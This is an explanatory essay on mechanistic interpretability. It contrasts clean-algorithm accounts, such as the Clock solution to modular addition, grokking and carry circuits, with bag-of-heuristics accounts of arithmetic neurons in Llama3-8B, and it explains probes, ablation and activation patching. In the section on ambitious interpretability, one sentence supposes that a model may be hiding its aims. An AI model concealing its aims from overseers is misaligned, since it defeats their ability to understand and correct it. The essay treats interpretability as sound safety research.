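# Clean algorithms or bags of heuristics: two pictures of how neural networks compute

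## What separates an algorithm from a set of heuristics inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps the program follows, and although the weights determine its output for any input, it isn't obvious from them how the network computes that output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the method by examining the network's parts, but they disagree about what kind of method it is. Some describe compact procedures like those in a textbook, while others describe large collections of narrow rules whose effects add up.

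To work out 226 − 68, a child who has learned column subtraction starts on the right. Because 6 is smaller than 8, she borrows a ten and gets 16 − 8 = 8. That leaves one ten in the middle column, so she borrows a hundred and gets 11 − 6 = 5. One hundred remains, so the answer is 158. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

A machine could look up the answer, 158, without working through any steps. A table of every subtraction of numbers from 0 to 300 whose answer is not negative needs 45,451 entries, and it would not contain the answer to 301 − 68.

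A machine can also get 158 by combining rules that are each too crude to find it. Suppose the machine keeps a score for every possible answer. One rule adds a point to all numbers from 150 to 180 whenever the true difference falls in that range. Another adds a point to all numbers ending in 8 whenever the inputs end in 6 and 8. A third uses only remainders after division by 3, and adds a point to every number that leaves 2 whenever the inputs leave 1 and 2.

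| Candidate answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 after division by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 collects three points. If the last-digit rule fails to fire, 158 ties with nine other numbers and the machine has to guess. The rule for 150 to 180 is real. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced it to a single unit of Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. The other two rules are invented, but they follow types that the same study describes.

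### The parts of a transformer

Llama3-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are chunks the size of a word, part of a word or a number. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" enters as four tokens, and 226 is not split into digits. Any method that works column by column would first have to recover the digits.

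The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running state the model keeps for each position in the text. The stream passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama3-8B. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that layers only add to the stream, so what earlier layers added stays available to later ones.

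The attention half of each layer moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one, then copies more information from the positions that match best. The answer to 226 − 68 has to appear after the equals sign, so attention must bring information about both numbers and the minus sign to that last position.

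The other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within one position. It consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, and then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. For an input x, the whole MLP therefore contributes

a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + a₃(x)·v₃ + …

where aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is its fixed vector. Only the activations change from one input to the next.

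After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token it could produce, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The final stream is a sum, so each neuron contributes one term to each logit, apart from a rescaling near the end. The first rule in the table above is a neuron that fires when the difference lies between 150 and 180 and whose fixed vector raises the logits of those numbers. Adding up contributions in this way is compatible with both an algorithm and a set of heuristics, because neurons in later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, and a chain of such steps can carry out an exact procedure as well as a rough tally.

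### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Three techniques supply most of the evidence about what goes on between input and output.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal vectors to predict some property of the input, for instance whether the answer to a subtraction is even. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and checks the sign. If it does well on new inputs, the vector contains the property in a form that is easy to extract, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe for parts of speech that succeeds by picking up word frequency, which correlates with them. A powerful probe given a vector that contains 226 and 68 could also learn to subtract them itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use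 probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods then have to confirm.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher switches off part of a network, either by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs, and measures the effect on the network's performance. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the network needs the part. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, warn that zeroing can push the network into states that never occur naturally, so that some of the damage comes from the method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which the result of such an intervention depended on the replacement value, the measure of success and the set of reference inputs.

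Activation patching replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. Usually, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, say 226 − 68, and on a different one, say 21 + 17, then repeats the second run with one activation copied from the first. If the output shifts from 38 towards 158, the copied part carries information that helps determine the answer. Nikankin and colleagues copied in the other direction. Either way, the copied activation may not match the rest of the run, and an effect can then come from a pathway that is normally inactive.

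Ablation and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part of a network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model. If five parts each carry enough of a signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, so each part is sufficient. But ablating any one of them changes nothing, because the other four remain, so no part is necessary. When many overlapping rules push towards the same answer, seeing little change after removing one rule therefore does not show that the rule was inactive.

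For this reason, the stronger studies combine methods. They usually look for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for a proposed circuit. Patching the circuit must restore the behaviour, ablating it must destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement must preserve the behaviour, and the effect must hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

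### Algorithm, heuristic, memorisation

An algorithm in a network is, roughly, a procedure that has a short description and gives the right answer across a whole class of inputs.

Computer scientists use a precondition to define which inputs a procedure must handle, and a postcondition to define what it guarantees for those inputs. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) uses the pair to describe what classical algorithms offer and neural networks usually lack. For column subtraction, the precondition is two whole numbers, the first at least as large as the second, and the postcondition is that the output equals their difference. Claims about networks are often vague about which inputs they cover, which matters because "correct for whole numbers up to 300" is a much weaker claim than "correct for whole numbers".

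Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes a formal standard for how short an algorithm must be. A network's full list of weights specifies a computation, so in a loose sense every network is already an algorithm, but Seiller rejects that reading as uninformative and requires compression. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm of size at most f(n), where f is a function that grows more slowly than n, such as the square root. With the square root, and with size counted in weights, a network of eight billion weights would need a description of at most about 89,000 symbols. Seiller leaves the choice of f open, so the standard can be stricter or looser. Seiller also notes that the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm falls towards zero as programs grow. This result covers all possible programs, and training does not draw networks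 from them at random, so the proportion may be different for trained networks.

The same paper points out that one program can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for example, has one version that takes remainders and another that subtracts repeatedly. Any program that implements the subtracting version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder, but a program that implements the remainder version need not subtract repeatedly. The question of which algorithm a network runs may therefore have more than one true answer.

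A heuristic is a narrow rule that helps on some inputs but may not always be right. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose outputs add up, with no further procedure organising them. The word "bag" means that their order doesn't matter. The phrase is now common in work on arithmetic. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses it to describe many specialised neurons that jointly produce an answer.

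*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) formally defines a network as memorising a dataset if it labels every example in it correctly. A network that had learned perfect column subtraction would also meet this definition. In arguments about mechanism, memorising means more narrowly that the network stores answers case by case, like the table of 45,451 entries.

Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between memorisation and an algorithm, and counting the subtractions covered shows why. An entry in the table covers one subtraction, the rule for 150 to 180 covers 4,216 of the 45,451, and column subtraction covers all of them and every larger case. These labels apply to how a network handles a particular task. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single language model contains mechanisms of very different sophistication, so there may be no one label for the whole model.

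### Short, correct and easy to read

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties as one: having a short description, being correct over the whole input range, and being easy for a person to follow. Column subtraction has all three, so it is a misleading model for procedures that have only some of them.

A short rule can be wrong, as "every fourth year is a leap year" is for 1900. A correct method can also be long. A subtraction table has no errors within its range and its entries are easy to check, but it is no shorter than the list of answers. A bag of heuristics could also be correct on every input in a finite range if it had enough rules and they overlapped in the right places. An error is therefore evidence against an exact procedure, or at least against its flawless execution, but a perfect score on a limited range does not establish that the network uses one.

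Of the three properties, ease of reading is most often mistaken for the other two. Seiller asks that an algorithm be "succinct and intelligible", but the formal definition measures only size, and a short description can still be hard to understand. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on one simple task. Some networks used a familiar procedure, while others used one that the researchers call less intuitive but still comprehensible. With less patience, they might have mistaken the unfamiliar procedure for a disorderly one. Conversely, a person can understand each of a thousand rules without knowing what they produce together.

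In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on formal explanations of networks, allows that an explanation could even be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. The group plans to feed the explanation to another algorithm, which would use it to estimate how the network behaves on average. Below, "clean" means having a short, exact description and "legible" means easy for a person to follow.

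### Three views and where they part

On the clean-algorithm view, if a task has a compact solution, a suitably trained network that masters the task tends to find that solution. Parts of the network that look disorderly are then either remnants of memorisation or parts that researchers do not yet understand.

On the bag-of-heuristics view, large models get most of their answers by adding up many narrow rules, and no shorter procedure underlies those rules. A model's accuracy depends on how many rules it has and how well they cover the inputs, so it should fail on patches of inputs that its rules cover poorly.

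On the remaining view, the choice between the two is badly posed, partly because an exact algorithm that runs in parallel can look like a collection of local rules when inspected piece by piece. On this view, a set of rules is an algorithm if a short description generates the whole set, which can't be determined by inspecting single neurons.

The views lead to different expectations on a number of points:

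- whether the arithmetic rules in language models are separate tricks or pieces of one method for adding numbers;
- whether a model trained on Othello or chess games computes the state of the board by a general procedure or by many local rules about moves;
- whether image classifiers respond to the shape of an object or keep a tally of small patches;
- whether language models carry intermediate results through a chain of reasoning or match surface patterns;
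- which kind of solution gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to reach, and whether small networks trained on one task are any guide to large ones;
- which experiments could tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics at all;
- what would count as a good explanation of a behaviour that thousands of overlapping rules produce;
- how far anyone can predict a model's conduct in situations unlike its training, which is where the dispute bears on safety.

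## The case for clean algorithms: networks trained on modular addition

Proponents of the clean-algorithm view also expect that, with enough patience, a researcher can work out a network's procedure from its weights. Their best example is a small transformer that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and concluded that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks".

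The task is modular addition: add two numbers, divide by a fixed number called the modulus, and keep the remainder. Clocks do this with modulus 12, so eight hours after nine o'clock is five o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used the prime number 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Their one-layer network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. It received the two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens. The input did not show that 6 comes after 5, so the network had to learn the order of the numbers from the answers.

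### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. Zhong and colleagues later called the procedure the Clock.

The network first gives each number an angle. For modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P. On an ordinary clock, P is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30°. The embedding, the table that converts tokens into vectors, stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The number 9 has the angle 270° and the point (0, −1), and 8 has the angle 240° and the point (−0.5, −0.866).

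The network then has to add the two angles, but it holds only coordinates, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. Two formulas from school trigonometry do the job:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 9 and 8, the cosine of the summed angle is 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × (−0.866) = −0.866, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.866) = 0.5. The point (−0.866, 0.5) lies at 150°, which is 270° + 240° = 510° less one full turn. At 30° per hour, 150° corresponds to 5. The procedure never divides by 12, because going around the circle discards the multiples of 12.

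These formulas multiply a value computed from a by a value computed from b, which a layer that only took weighted sums could not do. Attention can, because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the inputs. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four heads produced such products, the other two mainly amplified the circular signals, and the neurons completed the sums.

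Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c with

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and compute the last step as a weighted sum. In the clock example, 5 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score cos 30° ≈ 0.866, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

### Why the network uses several circles

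On a clock with 12 numbers, the runner-up scores 0.866, well below the right answer's 1. With modulus 113 and frequency 1, the runner-up scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. A network can widen a small gap by multiplying all its scores before converting them into probabilities, but it would have to multiply them by roughly 6,500 to make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as its neighbour. That takes large weights, and the training procedure included weight decay, which continually shrinks weights.

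Switching to a different single frequency does not help, because 113 is prime and changing k only rearranges the numbers around the same 113 points. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ones 8 away from the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, and they also score 0.998.

Adding frequencies together helps because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. An answer 8 away from the right one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so multiplying the totals by a little over 4 gives the same confidence that required multiplying by 6,500 before.

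McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In their experiments, networks rarely used a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues interpret the whole family of solutions as a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

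### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

A Fourier transform of the weights should help distinguish the Clock from memorisation. It rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies. The Clock needs only a few of these waves, whereas memorised answers should be spread across many. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that shared waves can represent the entire addition table, so a network need not store each entry separately.

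Nanda and colleagues found only six sizeable frequencies in the embedding, five of which mattered later in the network. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers could be approximated by ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55 per cent. Along those directions, the neurons' activity tracked the cosine or sine of w(a+b), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. A formula in a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

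A good fit could still miss what drives the output, so the researchers intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss. The loss rises as the network gives the right answer less probability. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
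| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

The most impressive result is in the row with the five cosines, where the Clock formula with five fitted coefficients replaces the network's own output. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 test questions would have added at least 0.00008 to the average loss, more than a thousand times the loss in the table, so the formula gets every test question right. It fits easily within the roughly 475 symbols that Seiller's square-root standard would allow for a network of this size, while the corresponding lookup table has 12,769 entries.

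"Fully" is still a slight overstatement. The five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and 79 neurons don't follow the single-frequency formulas closely. But the loss fell when the researchers removed the remainder, which suggests that it is mostly noise.

The result also holds in other networks. Four more runs from different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, which differed from run to run. Every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of it, although the fit was looser for two-layer transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained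 an image generator to draw the sum of two pictured numbers and found the products from the angle-addition formulas there too. However, Zhong and colleagues found that fixing the attention weights pushes a network towards a different procedure on the same circles, which they named the Pizza.

### Grokking

These networks learned the Clock only after a long period in which they seemed just to have memorised their training questions. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this pattern in *Grokking*. A network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples, does badly on unseen ones for a long time, and then improves sharply. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered the pattern after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

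In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, the network quickly reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training questions. Its accuracy on the test questions stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Once they knew the key frequencies, the researchers measured how much the network had relied on them at each stage by calculating the loss with only those frequencies kept in the logits, and the training loss with only those frequencies removed.

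For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and removing the key frequencies made no difference. From then to about epoch 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, so the network was increasingly relying on the circles, even though the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. During the middle period, test scores alone would have made the network look like a lookup table, although it already contained most of an algorithm.

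The delay depends on weight decay and on the share of all questions used in training. The network generalised straight away when trained on 60 per cent or more of the questions, but with 10 or 20 per cent it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. It never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch from memorising to generalising to weight decay, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorising the answers requires.

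### Carrying digits

In Nanda's task each number is a single token, so there is nothing to carry. Ordinary addition with one token per digit does involve carrying, which is awkward for a transformer because it writes the answer from left to right. The first digit of 555 + 448 = 1003 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through two columns that each add up to 9.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, examined a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers. The model used a short, legible procedure. For each middle digit of the answer, one attention head added the two digits in that column, another checked whether the column to the right produced a carry or added up to 9, and a third looked one column further for a carry. They correctly predicted from this that the model would fail in the rare cases where a carry had to travel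 through several columns. The model could do 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, and filled 60 per cent of the training data with hard cases such as long carries. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions each. The models could not have stored the answers, because they had about ten million weights and five-digit addition alone has ten billion possible questions.

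The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues recovered marks each column 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. It then works from the left and replaces each U with the mark of the column to its right. For 555 + 448 the marks are U, U, 1, so both uncertain columns become 1 and the first digit of the answer is 1. To get the remaining digits, it adds the carries 1, 1 and 0 to the last digits of the column sums, 9, 9 and 3, and keeps the last digit of each result, which gives 0, 0 and 3. The method is exact for any number of digits, but each model applies it only at the lengths it trained on.

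An automated search found every step of this algorithm, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. The attention heads that performed each step varied from model to model. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept the 48 parts on their map, out of 152, and fixed the rest at their average activity. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 parts instead. In a harsher test, they replaced the other parts' activity with activity from other inputs, and the model retained 62 per cent of its accuracy.

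Redundancy was a problem here too, since no single part was necessary. In a six-digit model that also subtracted, the mapped parts alone kept only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37 per cent on those with negative answers. The map had missed about ten attention heads that mattered only as a group, and restoring them raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94 per cent. The most detailed causal tests covered four models, and Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large ones. But Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar division of labour in two-layer models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles the carries.

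### What made these tasks tractable

The result was possible mainly because of the mathematics of modular addition. Adding a fixed number to every point on a circle rotates the circle, and when numbers are represented as waves, that rotation is a multiplication. A few products can therefore replace thousands of separate sums. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that an exact analysis of other operations on remainders would be hard, because some have no known formula of this kind.

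The researchers also knew what a good solution looked like, and the recurrent-network study gives this as its reason for choosing the task. They could check the network on every possible input. The network was trained only on this task, so its neurons did not also handle unrelated ones. The training conditions also helped, because weight decay penalised the memorised solution, which needed larger weights overall. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and they expect larger models to use more and larger circuits.

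### Ambitious interpretability

Ordinary language has few of these advantages. To make language models easier to interpret, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained them with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut each model down to the part responsible for a simple task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

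Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, builds a broader argument on this work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wants the field to keep aiming for a full understanding of networks, even though some researchers have turned to methods with quicker practical results. One reason is that the same behaviour can fit several explanations, particularly if a model is hiding its aims. Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. The other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works.

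Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress. They can replace a neuron's activity with what a written explanation predicts, or replace everything a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant, and see whether the model still performs. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. As a sign of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit that used over two dozen attention heads for one simple language behaviour. The sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are much smaller units than heads.

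The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, since Gao and colleagues built models to be readable and the 2022 study used an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. A commenter on the post objects more fundamentally that models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a complete explanation in their head. The commenter adds that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but considers pursuing it worth the risk.

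In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that special training may not be necessary, because people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. "Clean" here means understandable, and a neuron with one understandable job could be either a step in an algorithm or one of thousands of narrow rules.

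## The case for a bag of heuristics: arithmetic rules in language-model neurons

The best evidence that understandable neurons can implement narrow rules rather than steps in a compact procedure comes from arithmetic in ordinary language models. Arithmetic has exact procedures that fit on a page, so if large models learn clean algorithms for anything, they are likely to learn one for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models and concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

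The models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older ones, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four were trained to predict general text, with no extra training in arithmetic. Each problem had two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. The answer had to fit in a single token, which ruled out negative answers and anything above 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. Division answers were rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right.

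| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

Pythia and GPT-J are poor at arithmetic, and even their division scores are inflated, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. To find the relevant parts of each model, the researchers used only problems that the model answered correctly. The Llama models got most problems right, but Pythia got only one subtraction problem in 25 right. The details below are for Llama3-8B, and the researchers report similar results for the other three models.

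### Locating the neurons

The researchers patched activity from 21 + 17 into the run on 226 − 68, one attention head or MLP at a time, and gave each part the score

½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

where P is the probability of an answer before the replacement and P* is its probability afterwards. The score is high if the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

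Few attention heads scored highly. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator there, and a third copies the second number. Blocking information from earlier tokens into those source positions did not hurt performance, so each head copies information about a single token, and the two numbers come together only at the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads in all, and multiplication needed 20.

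A linear probe could extract the answer accurately only from that final position, and only from layer 16 onwards (the 32 layers are numbered from 0). The circuit in those later layers consists almost entirely of MLPs, so the MLPs must write the answer.

To check the circuit, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average activity over all the arithmetic prompts and calculated

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing))

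where N is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of problems right. If 158 had a logit of 19 and 168 a logit of 20, N would be 0.95, but the model would answer 168.

Patching single neurons narrowed the search further. For each operation, the 200 highest-scoring neurons in each layer from 16 onwards were enough for high faithfulness. These are about 1.5 per cent of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in total. For an average pair of operations, 54 per cent of the neurons selected for either one were selected for both.

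Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* that an even smaller group of neurons is essential for addition. When they set 320 neurons in Llama3-8B to zero, accuracy fell from 92.0 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1 per cent.

### Matching neurons to rules

To find out what each neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers on a grid. Many grids showed a pattern a person could name. For example, a neuron that responds when the two numbers differ by 150 to 180 produces a diagonal band. The researchers sorted the patterns into five types.

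| Type of rule | The neuron fires when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval | sums in the 250s |
| Remainder | one of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a given remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | one of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits in certain places | subtractions whose second number ends in 8 |
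| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions such as 68 − 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | a division has one of a few unrelated answers | quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

They then automated the matching. To test whether a subtraction neuron matches the rule "the answer lies between 150 and 180", for example, the program calculates the neuron's contribution to the right answer's logit on every subtraction. This is the neuron's activation multiplied by the amount its fixed vector raises that logit. The rule fits 4,216 subtractions, so the program takes the 4,216 on which the neuron contributes most and checks how many fit. If at least 60 per cent do, the neuron matches the rule. For rules about only one operand, the program ranks the problems by activation alone. By this test, 91 per cent of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

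That figure depends heavily on the list of rules and on the 60 per cent threshold, which the researchers set by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. The threshold is demanding for a narrow rule. For example, a neuron unrelated to the answer's size would score about 9 per cent on the rule for answers from 150 to 180. But the list also includes broad rules such as "the first number is even", which fits half of all problems, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50 per cent. When Du and colleagues applied the same method with a much shorter list, covering only the digits of the answer, it matched just 66 of their 320 neurons.

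The labels can also be imprecise. The addition neuron in the table matched three rules: sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300, and sums with 5 as the tens digit. The ten tokens it promotes most are the numbers 250 to 259, which none of the three rules describes exactly.

### 226 − 68, neuron by neuron

When the model computes 226 − 68, the first MLP adds information about each number, and attention then copies that information to the final position. One neuron in this MLP fires on numbers that end in 8, including 68.

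In layer 16, one subtraction neuron fires because the second number, 68, ends in 8. The tokens it promotes most include 369, 271 and 761, which are unrelated to the answer, 158, so its output is probably useful only to later layers. Another neuron fires when the second number is 5 to 25 more than a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 more than 50. Nikankin and colleagues call neurons like these, which depend on only one of the two numbers, indirect heuristics.

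Direct heuristics depend on both numbers and raise the logits of possible answers. One example is neuron 12439 in layer 24, the neuron for differences from 150 to 180, and another heuristic favours answers that end in 8. The model could separate 158 from 168 and 178 with a rule for the middle digit, like the rule for a middle digit of 5 that the researchers found among the addition neurons.

The indirect heuristics mean that the mechanism is not simply a tally, because some rules prepare information that others then use.

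### Removing and rewriting the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule by ablation. They set all the neurons that matched the rule to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit it and 100 that did not. The table gives the average accuracy after ablation, in per cent.

| Operation | Problems that fit the removed rule | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56 | 86 |
| Subtraction | 64 | 88 |
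| Multiplication | 80 | 89 |
| Division | 78 | 91 |

The paper reports that accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, which is slightly more than these averages imply. The gap between the two columns is 30 points for addition but only 9 for multiplication, so the evidence for specialised rules is much weaker for multiplication. The model still got most answers right after losing a rule. The researchers' explanation is that some neurons don't activate on problems they should respond to, and that each problem relies on several unrelated rules, so the remaining ones still favour the right answer.

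A second experiment therefore removed many rules at once. For each problem, the researchers used the numbers and the answer to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. In both Llama models, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The rule labels therefore identify neurons that a particular problem depends on.

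Du and colleagues also tried to produce specific wrong answers. For 120 + 16 = 136, they switched off the neurons most associated with answers ending in 6, and set the neurons associated with answers ending in 7 to their usual activity for such answers. The model then answered 137. Using the top 50 neurons for each digit, they got the last digit they wanted 81 per cent of the time and the tens digit they wanted 68 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage can make a model wrong, but producing a chosen wrong answer requires controlling the right neurons.

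However, the success rate depended on the digits. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95 per cent of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30 per cent. The distance between the digits should not matter if each digit had its own independent rules, so the pattern suggests that the rules share some structure. Later studies do find Fourier features behind them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small exploratory analysis, that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position. The knock-outs can't rule this out, because removing steps from an exact parallel procedure would also do most damage to performance on the problems that use those steps.

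The rules seem to apply to numbers regardless of how a problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models and found a core of neurons common to all three formats. The overlap was largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. The failures therefore came from how strongly the shared neurons fired, not from a separate set of rules for each format.

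### Why some answers are wrong

If a model relies on many rules, it might fail on a problem because too few rules apply, because the rules that should apply do not activate, or because they favour the right answer only weakly. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might not activate on 226 − 68.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly higher for the problems it answered correctly, and the researchers conclude that the errors come mainly from weak support for the right answer.

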